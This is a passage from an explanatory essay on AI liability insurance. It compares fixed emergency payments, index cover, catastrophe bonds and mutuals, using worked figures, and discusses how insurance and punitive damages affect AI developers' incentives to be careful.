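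That reply is convincing. Investors might also refuse to buy because they didn't understand the trigger, so a failed sale would be weak evidence about the risk. A mutual would have to set standards and audit developers before bonds could contribute much.

### A fixed payment first, and the rest later

Developers and insurers could combine ordinary liability cover with emergency payments like those made after Three Mile Island. Hospitals would enrol in advance. After a major attack, the insurer would pay each affected hospital a fixed $300,000 without asking it to give up any claims, and would deduct that amount from later compensation. The table applies four designs to the opening example, in which 200 hospitals lose $400 million in total. It assumes the ordinary policy covers up to $400 million and the index policy or bond up to $240 million.

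| Design | Within weeks | If the developer is liable | If the developer is not liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability cover | Nothing | Hospitals receive $400 million | Hospitals receive nothing |
| Index payment to the developer | The developer receives $240 million | Hospitals depend on the developer to pay them | The developer may keep $240 million |
| Bond with escrow | $240 million goes into escrow | Hospitals receive up to $240 million | Investors get their money back |
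| Fixed payments, then liability cover | Hospitals receive $60 million | Hospitals receive another $340 million | Hospitals keep $60 million |

Only the last design gives the hospitals money within weeks. It covers just 15% of their losses at first, but that could pay for temporary staff and replacement computers. However, the insurer loses $60 million if the developer turns out not to be liable. If that happens in three cases out of ten, these payments add an average of $18 million to the cost of each such incident.

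The fixed sum should be low enough that few hospitals lose less than they receive. A hospital that lost $100,000 would profit by $200,000, and the rule against profiting from insurance could become a problem again. Requiring a simple declaration of loss would reduce this risk without delaying payment much.

The insurers at Three Mile Island could start paying without an index because everyone knew which plant had failed. After a cyberattack, an insurer might not know for weeks whether a particular model was involved, and might worry that paying early would look like admitting liability. The Price-Anderson Act removes that worry for nuclear accidents, and an AI law could do the same. An index could help while the model's involvement is still uncertain. The number of affected hospitals and an official incident report would be enough to start the fixed payments, even if they were too imprecise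 to determine a $240 million payout. Starting the fixed payments on a false alarm would still cost money, but much less than paying out $240 million by mistake.

Like any direct payment to victims, the scheme suits organisations that can enrol in advance. A public agency might be better able than an insurer to find and pay members of the public.

### How liability and insurance affect developers' care

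Liability gives a developer a financial reason to prevent accidents, but only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer can pay $5 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its model causes $20 billion of damage. A safety measure that costs $60 million a year would halve that chance. It would save society an average of $100 million a year, so it is worth adopting. But without insurance it would save the developer an average of only $25 million a year, because the developer can't pay more than $5 billion.

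Insurance can improve or worsen this incentive, depending on the premium. The table assumes that the developer is liable for all the damage and cares only about its average costs. It leaves out the loading on the full cover.

| Arrangement | What the safety measure saves the developer each year | Worth $60 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $25 million | No |
| Full cover, with a premium that reflects the risk | $100 million | Yes |
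| Full cover, with the same premium for every developer | Nothing | No |
| A small catastrophe bond that costs $10 million a year | At most about $35 million | No |

In the second row, the insurer passes on the full benefit of the safety measure through a lower premium. The third row shows classic moral hazard. The last row uses $10 million, the annual premium that Reti and Weil consider plausible for one developer. They want safer developers to pay less, but a developer can't save more than its whole premium. With a premium that small, the audits and disclosures that investors demand would probably improve safety more than the price of insurance would.

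In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) similarly concludes that insurance makes an industry safer only if insurers reduce risk by more than the cover increases it by weakening policyholders' incentive to be careful. Insurers can reduce risk by inspecting companies, setting safety conditions and paying for research, but they have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, but the article gives examples on both sides.

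Trout recommends requiring developers by law to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably in a way that leads them to form a mutual. The law would forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the single company they insure. A developer with a pure captive would have the required policy, but no outsider would check its safety or share its losses. In a mutual, every member would pay for one member's disaster, so each would want the others to be careful. But if there were only a few members, they might be lenient with one another or refuse to share safety information with competitors.

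The terms of government cover also matter. Trout and colleagues describe the terrorism programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The Price-Anderson system, however, has earned the government a modest net income. Trout and colleagues suggest that a government could require security measures in return for covering AI catastrophes. They add that it could share summary results from its classified tests of frontier models, which could help insurers set premiums that reflect the risk.

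Scholars disagree about punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as a punishment. Trout and colleagues note that limiting them would make liability easier to insure. Weil would expand them, so that a developer whose model nearly caused a catastrophe would pay for the risk it took as well as the damage it did. Ordinary compensation does little to discourage such risks, because a near miss may leave few victims to compensate.
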